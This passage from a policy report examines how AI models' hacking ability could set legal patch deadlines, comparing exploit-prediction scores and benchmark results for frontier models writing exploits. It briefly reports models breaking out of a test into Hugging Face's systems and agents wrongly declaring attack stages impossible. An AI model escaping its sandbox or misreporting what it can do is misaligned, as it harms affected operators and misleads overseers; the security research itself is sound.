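AI companies have used both standards. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, though it lacked definitive evidence. Two months later, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model had already found and exploited serious flaws. Google DeepMind uses an intermediate "alert threshold". Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the threshold for cyber uplift in 2025, and the company began preparing safeguards, although it concluded that the model was still below the critical level.

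SB 53 lets the company choose its standard, provided that it follows what it published. The EU presumption resembles a "cannot be ruled out" standard in deciding which models are covered, and the code's safety margin brings the test for cyber offence closer to that standard. Nobody outside the process knows which standard the NSA applies.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has not enacted a legal duty that depends on an AI model's capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress might consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing of certain models before release. The service notes that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

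Most of the proposals do not clearly turn on hacking ability:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a testing program at the Department of Energy. Its trigger is compute, again 10^26 operations.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, would require evaluation before deployment. Its concern is discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, so the trigger is how an organization uses a system.
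- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a discussion draft. The Congressional Research Service describes it as outlining transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models.
- The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are more recent. The Center for American Progress calls them early attempts to deal with frontier risks and with the executive's power to restrict models. It wants any such power to be temporary and subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

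Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, contains the most explicit capability trigger. Under it, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI, including levels for cyberattacks, and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Developers would then know the thresholds in advance, which they don't under the executive order, and couldn't set their own, as they can in California.

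### The case for rules based on established practice

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants legislators to start with the immediate risks that recent incidents have demonstrated. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) use as their main example the OpenAI test in which models broke into parts of Hugging Face. They cite reports on the incident as evidence that longstanding precautions, such as stronger sandboxing (isolating a program from other systems) and monitoring, could have prevented it or limited the damage. They argue that new laws should close gaps that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

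Such a rule avoids most of the difficulties with thresholds. An inspector can check whether a test machine had an internet connection without measuring the model or reading classified benchmarks. The duty also applies to a model that scored just below a threshold, or that nobody tested properly. Someone still has to forecast harm, though, because the EFF paper is concerned with tests and tasks that have a "high likelihood of causing harm", and that likelihood depends partly on what the model can do.

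The main reply is that established practice is based on attackers people have already faced. A sandbox that held last year's model may contain a flaw that this year's model can find. The models in the Hugging Face incident used previously unknown flaws, so "stronger sandboxing" has to mean a sandbox strong enough to hold the model inside it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* applies this reasoning to safeguards in general, making them stricter for more dangerous models.

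Sandboxing a test also doesn't stop customers from misusing a model after its release. Even if Anthropic had isolated Mythos Preview perfectly during testing, it would still have had to decide whether to sell it to everyone. Ordinary precautions such as monitoring accounts would help, but how strict they should be, and whether to release the model at all, depend on what an attacker could do with it.

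The EFF's argument is therefore strongest for accidents during a company's own tests, where basic precautions are easy to take and a threshold would only delay them. For release decisions, practice-based rules can set a minimum for every model, but they need a capability trigger to determine when that minimum is no longer enough.

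## Evidence from exploit-prediction scores

Patch deadlines require judgments about hundreds of thousands of flaws, too many for analysts to examine individually, whereas a capability threshold requires a judgment about one AI model at a time. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) automates part of this work. Its score for each published CVE is the estimated probability that someone will try to exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. A law could, for example, require a fix within 14 days for any flaw that scores above 10%.

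### How EPSS produces a score

FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, hosts the expert group behind EPSS and publishes new scores every day for free. The security company Empirical Security runs the model. The fifth and current version went live on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*.

The fullest public description is of version 3, by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. That version works as follows:

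1. The system collects 1,477 facts about each flaw. They include the software's vendor, the type of programming mistake, the flaw's age, its severity ratings, how often people mention it on Twitter and whether anyone has published exploit code.
2. Four organizations with worldwide networks of sensors supply records of attacks. For each flaw and each day, the data show whether any sensor recorded an attempt to exploit it.
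3. A machine-learning program builds a series of decision trees that predict the attempts from the facts. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
4. Every day, the finished model turns the latest facts about each flaw into a new score.

EPSS estimates the chance that at least one attempt to exploit a flaw will be recorded anywhere in the sensor networks. An attempt counts even if it fails or the targeted machine does not have the flaw. In the earlier comparison of costs, the probability *p* was instead the chance of a successful attack on one system. There may be a 90% chance that someone attacks a flaw somewhere this month, but only a 1% chance that anyone uses it to break into a particular agency's server.

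The scores are meant to be calibrated, so that about 20% of the flaws with a score of 0.2 are attacked in the following 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues compared the scores for 1 December 2022 with the exploitation attempts that sensors recorded over the next 30 days and found a close match. They also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so zero is perfect. It was 0.016, compared with roughly 0.039 if every flaw had been given the average probability of about 4%.

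### What a cut-off catches and what it misses

A yes-or-no duty needs a cut-off, and two measures describe how well a cut-off works:

- Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule flags.
- Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit.

Jacobs and colleagues compared several rules on the same 30 days of attempts. The two efficiency figures marked "about" below follow from their other results.

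| Rule | Share of all flaws flagged | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% | about 46% |
| Highest 15% of EPSS scores | 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| CVSS severity of 9.1 or more | 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| CVSS severity of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | about 6% |
| Listed in the KEV catalog | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

Sensors recorded attempts to exploit almost 8,000 flaws in that period. The 0.36 cut-off flags about 6,700 flaws, including 5,300 of the targeted ones, and misses the other 2,500. Lowering the cut-off to 0.088 flags about 7,300 more, of which only 1,100 were targeted. Owners would have to fix between six and seven extra flaws for each additional targeted one.

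The KEV catalog's coverage is low partly because the sensors count any attempt, while CISA lists a flaw only if it meets further conditions. Almost half of the listed flaws had no recorded attempt that month. Attackers may have stopped using them or used them only against a few targets without sensors.

Published results for the same cut-off can also differ. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* reports that a 2024 study by FIRST and the Cyentia Institute, a research company, found about 80% coverage and 50% efficiency at a 10% cut-off. UpGuard's *What is Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* gives 63% coverage at that cut-off. The results depend on the model version, the date and the attack data.

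### The chance that someone has already exploited a flaw

EPSS looks ahead, but a regulator may also want to know which flaws attackers have already used without CISA listing them. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), propose estimating this from a flaw's past scores. They divide the time since its first score into 30-day windows and take the score on the first day of each, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Then

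probability of past exploitation ≥ 1 − (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₙ).

Each bracket is the chance that sensors observed no exploitation in one window. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance of no exploitation in any window, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance of at least one. If the last window is incomplete, its score is reduced in proportion to its length.

Suppose a flaw has a score of 0.05 in each of twelve windows, which together cover roughly a year. The chance that no one exploited it is 0.95¹², or about 54%, so the chance that someone did is about 46%. Mell and Spring give the example of CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in an add-on for the website software WordPress. Its score never rose above 0.16, but over 20 windows the formula gives a probability of 0.70.

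They call the result a lower bound because EPSS is designed not to use records of past attacks as an input. Attackers who have found a working method tend to keep using it, so the scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited. Missing scores also reduce the result.

Multiplying the brackets assumes that the windows are independent, meaning that the chance of attack each month doesn't depend on what happened before. Suppose 100 flaws each have a score of 0.05 every month for a year. If attackers exploit five at random each month, they will have exploited about 46 by the end of the year. If they exploit the same five every month, the total will be five. The scores are correct every month in both cases, but in the second case the formula gives 46% when the true share is 5%.

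This makes the lower bound doubtful. Mell and Spring support the bound by pointing out that attackers reuse what works, but such reuse produces this kind of dependence. A score that is too low after the first attack doesn't matter, because the formula estimates only whether there has been at least one attack. Mell and Spring accept that wrongly assuming independence could amplify errors, and that the formula's margin of error is unknown.

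A rough check also suggests that the formula can overestimate. Applied to all 273,979 CVEs with scores in January 2025, it implied that attackers had exploited 14.6% of them, but the sensors behind EPSS had recorded attempts against only 6.4% of CVEs in the six and a half years to the end of 2022. The check is rough because the periods and data differ and early EPSS scores were less accurate.

The formula would also make a poor trigger because each new window can only raise the result. A duty that began at 50% would never lapse, even if attackers lost interest in the flaw. The formula is more useful for finding flaws that CISA should investigate for the KEV catalog, which is one of its proposed uses.

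### How often the scoring systems disagree

CVSS, the severity scale from 0 to 10, contains no forecast. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formula for version 3. For most flaws, the base score is the sum of an exploitability part and an impact part:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

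impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

An analyst chooses a category for each property, and the standard assigns a number to each category. If anyone can exploit a flaw over a network without a login, special conditions or a victim's help, the exploitability part is about 3.9. If exploiting the flaw lets the attacker read all data, change anything and shut the system down, the impact part is about 5.9. The standard adds the unrounded parts and rounds the total up to 9.8. Every flaw with these properties gets the same score, so many flaws tie near the top of the scale.

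In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores that 38,368 flaws published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 had 30 days after publication. They assumed that analysts could examine only 5% of the flaws, or 1,919, and counted how many on each score's list CISA added to the KEV catalog within the next 180 days.

CISA added 40 of the flaws in that time. The EPSS list contained 16 of them and the CVSS list five. Flaws tied at 9.8 filled 1,678 places on the CVSS list, with those published earlier chosen first. The best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the CVSS count only to nine. Neither list contained 21 of the 40.

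Across the two scales' lists, 3,570 flaws appeared at least once. Only 268 of them were on both lists, and the other 92% were on just one.

EPSS lost its lead over CVSS for flaws published in the first quarter of 2026. Of the 11 that CISA later listed, CVSS caught four and EPSS caught three. EPSS's 2025 success rate would predict four or five, so the shortfall is too small to show that EPSS had become worse.

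For CVE-2025-68613, a legal duty based on CVSS scores would have applied at a different time from one based on EPSS scores. Seven days after publication, the flaw had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS score of 3.5%. By day 30, the CVSS score that the researchers used had changed to 8.8, because a rating from a higher-priority source had become available, and the EPSS score had risen to 63.8%. A duty for flaws with a CVSS score of at least 9 would therefore have applied on day 7 but not on day 30, while the reverse is true of a duty for EPSS scores above 10%. CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on day 82.

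Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, added SSVC, the source of CISA's automation label, and the Exploitability Index, which predicts exploitation from a flaw's description and the affected product's history. They applied all four systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024, and a security team assigned the SSVC labels by hand. Only five flaws were in the top 100 under all four.

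The researchers also sorted the scores into bands and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of different systems. The banding somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because an EPSS score of 0.3 is high but falls in a low band. CVSS and EPSS rankings were weakly to moderately correlated.

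Their most damaging result for EPSS was that only 19.9% of 1,226 flaws in the KEV catalog had reached a score of 0.5 in any monthly reading before CISA listed them. Another 22.4% had no earlier score at all. But a flaw can be exploited without ever having a high score. A flaw with a 5% chance of being exploited each month has up to a 46% chance over a year, and there are so many low-scoring flaws that attackers will use some of them. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that EPSS forecasts badly, but a legal cut-off of 50% would still have missed about four in five of these flaws before CISA listed them.

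Scores can be especially low for industrial equipment. Hellsten and colleagues compared four systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. They attribute the very low EPSS scores to substations being hard to attack for profit. To get usable numbers, they converted the 30-day probability to a one-year probability by assuming that it stayed constant. A 10% trigger would probably exempt much of this equipment, even though a government could attack it to cause a blackout rather than to make money.

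### Language models and SSVC labels

SSVC takes an analyst's time for every flaw, so language models are an obvious way to produce more labels. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT 4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek R1 on 384 flaws. They worded the request twelve ways, repeated each request three times and compared the answers with CISA's published labels. CISA doesn't publish labels for the harm to a particular organization, so they invented three settings, including a power plant and a leisure center. The test took more than 165,000 queries.

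Gemini had the best result, an F1 score of 0.79 on whether attackers were already exploiting the flaw. F1 combines efficiency and coverage into a score with a maximum of 1. When the researchers turned the labels into recommended actions, Gemini was right in about 22,200 cases, or a little over half. In about 11,900 cases it recommended more urgency than CISA's labels justified. The other three models gave too-urgent recommendations more often than correct ones.

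These models are old, so the results are a poor guide to what current models could do. The CISA automation labels used to score them also contain errors, since VulnCheck found inconsistencies in them. But overstating urgency is a serious mistake in a patching rule, because even a small share of false alarms can cancel most of the benefit of patching faster.

### Why a low score says little about AI

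EPSS forecasts attacks that sensors will record, not what an attacker could do with a new AI model. Mythos Preview wrote its Firefox exploits in Anthropic's tests, so sensors had no attack to record. Such a result can affect a flaw's score only if it changes one of the inputs to EPSS, for instance because someone publishes the exploit code.

Most of the sensors detect an attack by its signature, a known pattern in the data. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that these sensors miss attacks for which nobody has written a signature. An AI agent that varied its method for every target might therefore go unrecorded more often than a conventional script. The sensors also mostly monitor internet-facing networks and are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices, cars and industrial systems. Flaws without a CVE, such as mistakes in a cloud provider's own code, get no score.

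EPSS also learns from past attacks, so it can lag behind new methods. The final version 3 model used one year of data, to the end of October 2022. Its accuracy declined slightly over the next two years, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Daily score updates reflect new facts about a flaw, but they do not change how the model weighs each fact.

In the past, published exploit code usually meant that a skilled person had considered the flaw worth several days of work. If an AI model can write an exploit for a few dollars, published code may become a weaker sign of attackers' interest, or attackers may start using many more flaws. Only new attack data can show which is happening. Cheap exploit code also makes exploit-prediction scores easier to manipulate.

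A high score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. The sensors are best at detecting mass attacks, which are usually automated, so a high score supports the conclusion that attackers can automate exploitation. A low score may only mean that nobody has tried to exploit the vulnerability yet. Under FedRAMP's presumption about automation, a cloud provider should not be able to use a score of 0.01 to prove that automation is impossible.

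### When a prediction prevents the attack

A legal duty based on a forecast can make the forecast look wrong. Suppose 100 flaws each have a score of 0.3, so attackers would normally try to exploit about 30 of them. A law then requires owners to fix all 100 within three days. Attackers find few vulnerable machines and lose interest, and sensors record attempts against only ten of the flaws. The rule's efficiency, meaning the share of fixed flaws that attackers tried to exploit, falls from 30% to 10%, even though the rule worked as intended.

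A legislator who saw only the 10% figure might repeal the law as wasteful. Retraining the model on the new attack data could lead to a similar mistake. Such flaws might then score 0.08, below a 10% cut-off, and the duty would end. Owners would stop hurrying, and the attacks could return.

The effect is probably weaker for EPSS than for a forecast of successful break-ins, because EPSS also counts attempts against patched machines. Mell and Spring describe the opposite problem, in which many scanners keep trying to exploit a flaw after the systems that matter have been patched. The effect would also be small if a rule covered only a small share of the world's vulnerable machines, as a rule for US federal agencies would.

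A regulator could test whether the duty prevents break-ins by comparing flaws just below and just above the cut-off of 0.1. Flaws with scores of 0.099 and 0.101 should be almost equally attractive to attackers. If break-ins on the regulated systems are clearly rarer through flaws just above the cut-off than through flaws just below it, the duty is probably preventing some.

### The case for scores over severity ratings

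Defenders of EPSS can accept these limits and still prefer it to CVSS. A CVSS base score contains no information about AI models' abilities either, and it doesn't rise when someone publishes an exploit. Empirical Security calculated that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7 would mean fixing 50.7% of flaws and would cover 74.6% of those exploited in the following month. About 6% of the fixed flaws would be among those exploited. EPSS version 4 could achieve similar coverage by flagging 6% of flaws, and 47% of the flagged flaws would be among those exploited.

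Version 5 is better at ranking exploited flaws above others. Empirical Security reports an improvement from 0.514 to 0.633 on the same data, using a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The company also points out that Anthropic has recommended EPSS to security teams facing a surge of flaws found with AI.

Empirical Security sells support for EPSS, and its comparison uses the same kind of attack data that EPSS is trained on. This choice of data favors EPSS over CVSS, which was never meant to predict attacks. The test by Martinuz and Ceravolo is fairer because it uses later KEV listings. In that test, EPSS still had about three times the coverage of CVSS in 2025, but it missed 24 of the 40 flaws.

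CERT/CC also objects that only a handful of people can see the code and data, and even members of FIRST's own EPSS group generally cannot. Outsiders can test how well the scores perform but cannot check why a particular flaw received 0.09 instead of 0.11. This matters little when a company is choosing what to patch first, but much more if the difference between those scores determines whether the company has broken the law.

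### What a score-based duty would look like

No binding rule found so far uses a particular EPSS score to trigger a patch deadline. CISA's June directive does not include the score among its four questions. *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, presents EPSS as a resource alongside CVSS.

India goes further. In July 2025, its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, published audit guidelines that require auditors to classify flaws using both CVSS and EPSS, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva. A circular from India's National Stock Exchange states that regulated entities "shall follow" the guidelines. Auditors must therefore use the EPSS score, but the score does not itself trigger a legal duty.

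The 10% figure has some precedent as a measure of danger. SecurityBrief reports that FIRST estimated how many flaws pose an immediate practical risk by counting KEV entries and flaws with EPSS scores above 10%. But the EPSS SIG, the group behind EPSS, argues in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning* that no cut-off is right for everyone, and that any cut-off treats nearly identical scores differently.

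If a law required owners to fix a flaw on an internet-facing machine within 14 days of its score first exceeding 10%, the deadlines would often differ from CISA's. An automatable flaw that gives total control but has a score of 6% would have no deadline, while CISA allows three days. A flaw that is not automatable, gives partial control and has a score of 40% would have a 14-day deadline, while CISA allows 60 days unless the flaw is in the KEV catalog.

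The law would need a default rule for flaws without a score. Koscinski and colleagues found no score for 142 of their 600 Microsoft flaws on the day of the last release in their sample. The law would also need a separate duty for flaws with confirmed attacks, because FIRST advises that evidence of exploitation should override the score.

New versions of the model create a harder problem. Empirical Security's *EPSS* shows that the same cut-off produced a different amount of work after version 4 replaced version 3, mainly because of new data on malware. The switch to version 5 on 15 June 2026 could have changed legal duties without any change in the law or the flaws. A law could name one version, but that version would slowly become less accurate.

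The law could instead cover the 5% of flaws with the highest scores, which would keep the share of flaws to fix stable. But the duty would not expand if attackers became more capable, so it would still cover only 5% of flaws even if AI made half of them easy to exploit.

A law could also combine several signals. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, treat a flaw as urgent if its CVSS score is at least 7 and it is either in the KEV catalog or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. They tested this method on 28,377 flaws, using security companies' reports of exploitation. It marked 85.6% of the exploited flaws as urgent and cut urgent work by about 95% compared with relying on CVSS.

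The severity condition would be risky in a law because about one in six KEV entries has only a medium or low rating, so the rule would postpone fixes for some flaws that attackers are known to use. A legislator who wanted fewer false negatives could apply the condition only to flaws that qualify through their EPSS score, and let a KEV listing start the duty by itself.

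## Evidence from testing whether AI can exploit a flaw

Exploit-prediction scores depend on recorded attacks. Testers can find out more directly what a new AI model could do by showing it a flaw and checking whether it produces a working exploit.

Testing whether AI can exploit flaws can measure a model's general ability, or whether AI can exploit a particular flaw on a particular system. Most published tests measure general ability, while CISA and FedRAMP ask about individual flaws. If a model exploits 40% of the flaws in a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), an agency still doesn't know whether the model could exploit the flaw in its own system.

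### How well models hack in general

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses two kinds of test. In one, the capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of these expert-level challenges.

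The other kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to take over. AISI estimates that its 32-step range "The Last Ones" would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, with 100 million tokens for each. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, and *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank these models, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

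*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from about fifteen benchmarks. It finds that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits, roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker, because the companies that found so many with Mythos Preview were probably also spending much more on the search. The result on exploits matters more for patch deadlines, because a deadline concerns a flaw that someone has already found.

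System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, describe still stronger models. OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 equals or exceeds Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview. The detailed results for Mythos Preview therefore underestimate what the best models can do now.

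### Tests on individual flaws

The Firefox study by Xiao and colleagues reports results for each flaw, which makes it close to the kind of assessment a patching rule would require. For each of the 18 patches, the model received the public code change, the name of the affected component and Mozilla's severity rating, but had no internet access. It had three attempts to cause a crash and three more to turn the crash into an exploit, with three million tokens for each. Mythos Preview caused crashes using 14 of the flaws and wrote exploits for eight. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model tested without its safeguards, wrote exploits for two.

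Another test covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, which is the core of the operating system and has no public source code. The model received Microsoft's public notice and the program files from before and after the patch, and attacked a live copy of Windows Server 2025. Mythos Preview again wrote eight exploits, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The total cost was $15,700, or about $2,000 per successful exploit.

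Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these and wrote a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group. Triggering a flaw doesn't show that it can be exploited, so most of the ratings may still be right. But Microsoft calibrated them to human researchers, so they are weak evidence of what AI can exploit.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Google's V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel. Each model had one two-hour attempt per flaw and received the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch. Mythos Preview used 157 of the flaws (17%) to run its own code, and GPT-5.5 used 120 (13%).

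Wang and colleagues first ran the tests with standard protections, such as randomized memory locations, switched off. When they repeated the successful tasks with these protections on, Mythos Preview still exploited 45 of the 157 flaws it had exploited before, and GPT-5.5 exploited 21 of its 120.

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) left the standard protections on throughout. They gave each model the patches for 41 flaws in V8 and up to 300 turns per flaw, with each turn consisting of one round of reasoning and one action. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 through 18 of the flaws, while the eight public models almost never gained full control. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's total rises to 21 when it includes runs in which the test software gave the model advice on using its budget.

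### Exploits for hundreds of CVEs

Other researchers have tried to automate exploitation for many CVEs at low cost, in work that goes back to 2024. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a test from that year in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of the published flaws in a set of only 15, while every other model tested scored zero. The result is now of historical interest.

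*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduced CVE-GENIE, a system that rebuilds the affected software from its source code and then attacks it. Shaikh (2026) reports in *FORGE* that CVE-GENIE succeeded on 51% of 841 CVEs, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Shaikh's own system, FORGE, uses public information about the CVE to write a small application that contains the vulnerable component, then attacks that application. With a limit of $2.50 per flaw, it triggered 409 of 603 flaws, or 67.8%. In 328 of these cases it achieved a more serious result, such as stealing data, and 33 of the 328 were full compromises.

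The agent in *NICE* (2026) received only a CVE identifier but could look up published information, including existing exploits. It used an inexpensive model and had limits of 90 minutes and $2 per flaw. An independent evaluator accepted 60 of its 110 reproductions. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of Linux kernel flaws, the better of two settings succeeded on 56 flaws. Lee and Brumley describe this as crashes for 56% of the flaws, which implies a sample of about 100.

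To compare such results, the security company Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. It is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. GPT-5.5, for example, cost an average of $34.55 per attempt in ExploitGym. Its 898 attempts cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 for each of its 120 successes. The same calculation for the other studies gives:

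| Test | What counted as success | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NICE* | A reproduction that the evaluator accepted | 60 of 110 | $1.34 |
| Shaikh | Triggering the flaw in a purpose-built application | 409 of 603 | $2.21 |
| *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* | Retrieving hidden text from the rebuilt software | 51% of 841 | about $5.40 |
| *Patch-to-PoC* | Crashing the Linux kernel | 56 of about 100 | about $7 |
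| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Running code with protections off | 120 of 898 | about $260 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Full control of a live system | 8 of 21 | about $2,000 |

The studies used different models and limits, but much of this wide range comes from how each one defined success. The claim that "AI can exploit most CVEs for a couple of dollars" is true only if triggering a flaw in a simplified program counts as exploiting it. Even the highest figure is small compared with the $2 million break-in in the earlier cost comparison.

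Shaikh also compared success rates with EPSS scores. The rate was 68.6% for flaws with the lowest scores and 62.5% for those with the highest. This supports the view that a low score is a poor guide to what AI can exploit. However, almost 95% of the sample had scores below 10%, and the tests used purpose-built applications, which are easier to exploit than real ones.

### Why a success may not carry over to a real system

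Researchers tend to choose flaws for which they can check automatically whether an attack worked. Xiao and colleagues picked Windows flaws that let an ordinary user gain full control, because a simple command can confirm success. Shaikh left out memory-safety flaws in programs written in C and C++. An agency therefore can't apply the success rates from these samples directly to its own list of open flaws.

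The hints are less of an advantage than they may seem, because attackers can study published patches too. The triggering input in ExploitGym is a bigger advantage, because a real attacker would often have to create one. If an agent finds a published exploit, as it could in *NICE*, its success may show only that it can reproduce someone else's work. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested agents on 80 web CVEs and found that they did poorly with incomplete information. They also failed consistently on services that had several components and required a login. Those agents are over a year old, so the results are more useful for deciding what testers should disclose than for judging what current models can do.

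Laboratory targets are also easier than most real ones. AISI's ranges have no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. The Firefox exploits worked against the browser's JavaScript engine alone, and Shaikh's applications lack logins and firewalls. But AI models can break into real systems too, as they did with parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

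A model may also pass a test by exploiting a different flaw from the one being tested. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured the hidden text in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a flaw other than the one named in the task. These 69 results prove that the target was insecure, but not that the named flaw was exploitable. Anyone using a test to set a patch deadline has to check which flaw the model used.

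Even a working exploit for the flaw being assessed may not answer CISA's question of whether attacks on it can be automated. The eight Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine, so an attacker must first find another way in. A "not automatable" label for those flaws could therefore still be correct.

### Why a failure may say more about the test

Many failures happen before the attack begins. Of CVE-GENIE's 412 failures, 110 came from problems setting up the target, 198 from limits on time or cost, and 52 from other technical errors. The agent may have had a fair chance in only the remaining 50 or so. FORGE failed to exploit 194 flaws, and in 179 of those cases it never built a working application to attack. Shaikh warns that even the other 15 failures don't show that those flaws are unexploitable.

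Results can also depend on how many tokens and how much time a model is given. AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens allowed models to solve about 8% of its tasks for the first time. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had further successes when Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six.

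Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, tested agents using two models whose weights anyone can download. When the agents could decide when to stop, they did so before using their 2,000 turns in more than 90% of runs. On 21 ExploitBench flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, the score of one model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, rose from 32.4% to 67.0% when the researchers made it continue and changed how it kept track of its work. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% with 300 turns. These scores measure the share of exploitation stages completed, not the share of flaws fully exploited.

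The agents often justified stopping by saying that a stage of the attack was impossible. In the cases that Kang and colleagues compared, one model went on to achieve the "impossible" stage 10.6% of the time and the other 13.7%. An AI agent's statement that a flaw is unexploitable is therefore poor evidence for deciding whether to patch it.

Safeguards can also hide a model's ability to exploit flaws. CyberScoop reported that Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in a set of open-source projects without its safeguards and 1% with them. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's standard filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that a model's own refusals have a similar effect. An ordinary customer who asks a public model to attack a flaw may therefore be testing its safeguards rather than its ability, while an attacker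 may use a model that has no safeguards.

Many testers also lack access to the strongest model. *Firefox 147*, an extract from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, describes 250 attempts to exploit crashes in the Firefox engine. Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4% of them and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%. A tester who had only Opus 4.6 could have concluded that AI could almost never exploit these crashes. Testing with one strong model is not enough either, since GPT-5.5 exploited 26 flaws in ExploitGym that no other model exploited in the two-hour runs.

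### What failed attempts can prove

Suppose a tester removes all these problems, and a model still fails 20 times to exploit a flaw. Let *q* be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest value of *q* that the tester can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

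For 20 failures, *q* is about 14%. An attacker with that success rate would have about a one in three million chance of failing 100 times in a row. The table gives the result for other numbers of failures.

| Failures, with no success | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance that 100 attempts at this rate include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 14% | almost 100% |
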